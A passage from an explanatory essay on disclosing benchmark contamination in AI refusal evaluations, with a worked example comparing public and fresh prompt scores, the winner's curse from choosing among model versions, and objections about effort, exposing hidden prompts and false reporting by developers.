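| **Score on fresh prompts** | 360 of 400 refused (90%) |
| **Difference** | 2.75 points (95% interval −1.1 to +6.6) |
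| Same difference in an unexposed model | 1 point (85% on public prompts, 84% on fresh ones) |
| **Use in development** | Public test run on 20 versions and used to choose one; fresh prompts run once, after the choice |

The best estimate is that the public score is 2.75 points too high, and the unseen public prompts give the same estimate. But the interval includes zero. The developer would need about 6,000 prompts in each set to narrow the margin of error to 1 point. Writing more fresh prompts would not be enough, because chance variation in the 400 public ones alone contributes a margin of about 2.5 points.

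The unexposed model's results suggest that the fresh prompts are slightly harder, which would reduce the estimated optimism to 1.75 points. This adjustment also adds uncertainty, and the margin of error would be about 6 points if the two models' results varied independently.

The last entry affects how to interpret the difference. The developer chose among 20 versions by their scores on the public test, so some of the 2.75 points may come from the winner's curse. The fresh score avoids this problem because the developer chose the version before running the fresh prompts. If the developer now revises the model and runs the fresh prompts again, the entry should say "twice".

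An outside evaluator could not complete the row for seen and unseen prompts, and would have to write "unknown (unverifiable)" for direct contamination. They could still report the fresh score and the difference, and add a sensitivity interval like the one in *CleanScore* to show how the result depends on their assumptions about the two sets.

### Objections

A developer can publish the share of test items it found in its training data without publishing the data, as Meta did for Llama 3. Developers can therefore report overlap even if they consider their training data a trade secret. A developer that considers even this share too revealing can write "unknown (withheld)", so that readers at least know an answer exists.

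A stronger objection is that the form would take too much work. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations, and a complete record for each would make it very long. But evaluators already have much of the information, including their own transcripts and, usually, scores for subgroups. Writing fresh prompts that match the old ones takes the most work, so developers could do this only for the scores they rely on when deciding whether to release a model. A shared hidden set such as AILuminate's would also spread that work over many models.

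Disclosure could also damage the test by exposing hidden prompts. A record can leave them out, but someone still has to compare them with the training data, and the evaluator and developer may not want to share their data with each other. The evaluator could send the developer hashes, short codes computed from each prompt, but these would reveal exact copies and miss paraphrases. A secure enclave like the one in Google's pilot could in principle compare the full texts, although the pilot used it to run a model, not to search training data.

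The hardest problem is that a developer can fill in the form falsely or carelessly. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that the form has five places where a developer can write "controlled" without evidence, and warn that a standard followed only as a ritual would be worse than none. Their checking software can flag a claim that lacks supporting details, but it cannot tell whether the details are true. An honest developer could therefore look worse than one that makes false claims. Measured results are harder to fake than a one-word assurance, especially if an independent evaluator holds the fresh prompts. A developer that included a random selection of test items in training could also report the measured effect of exposure.
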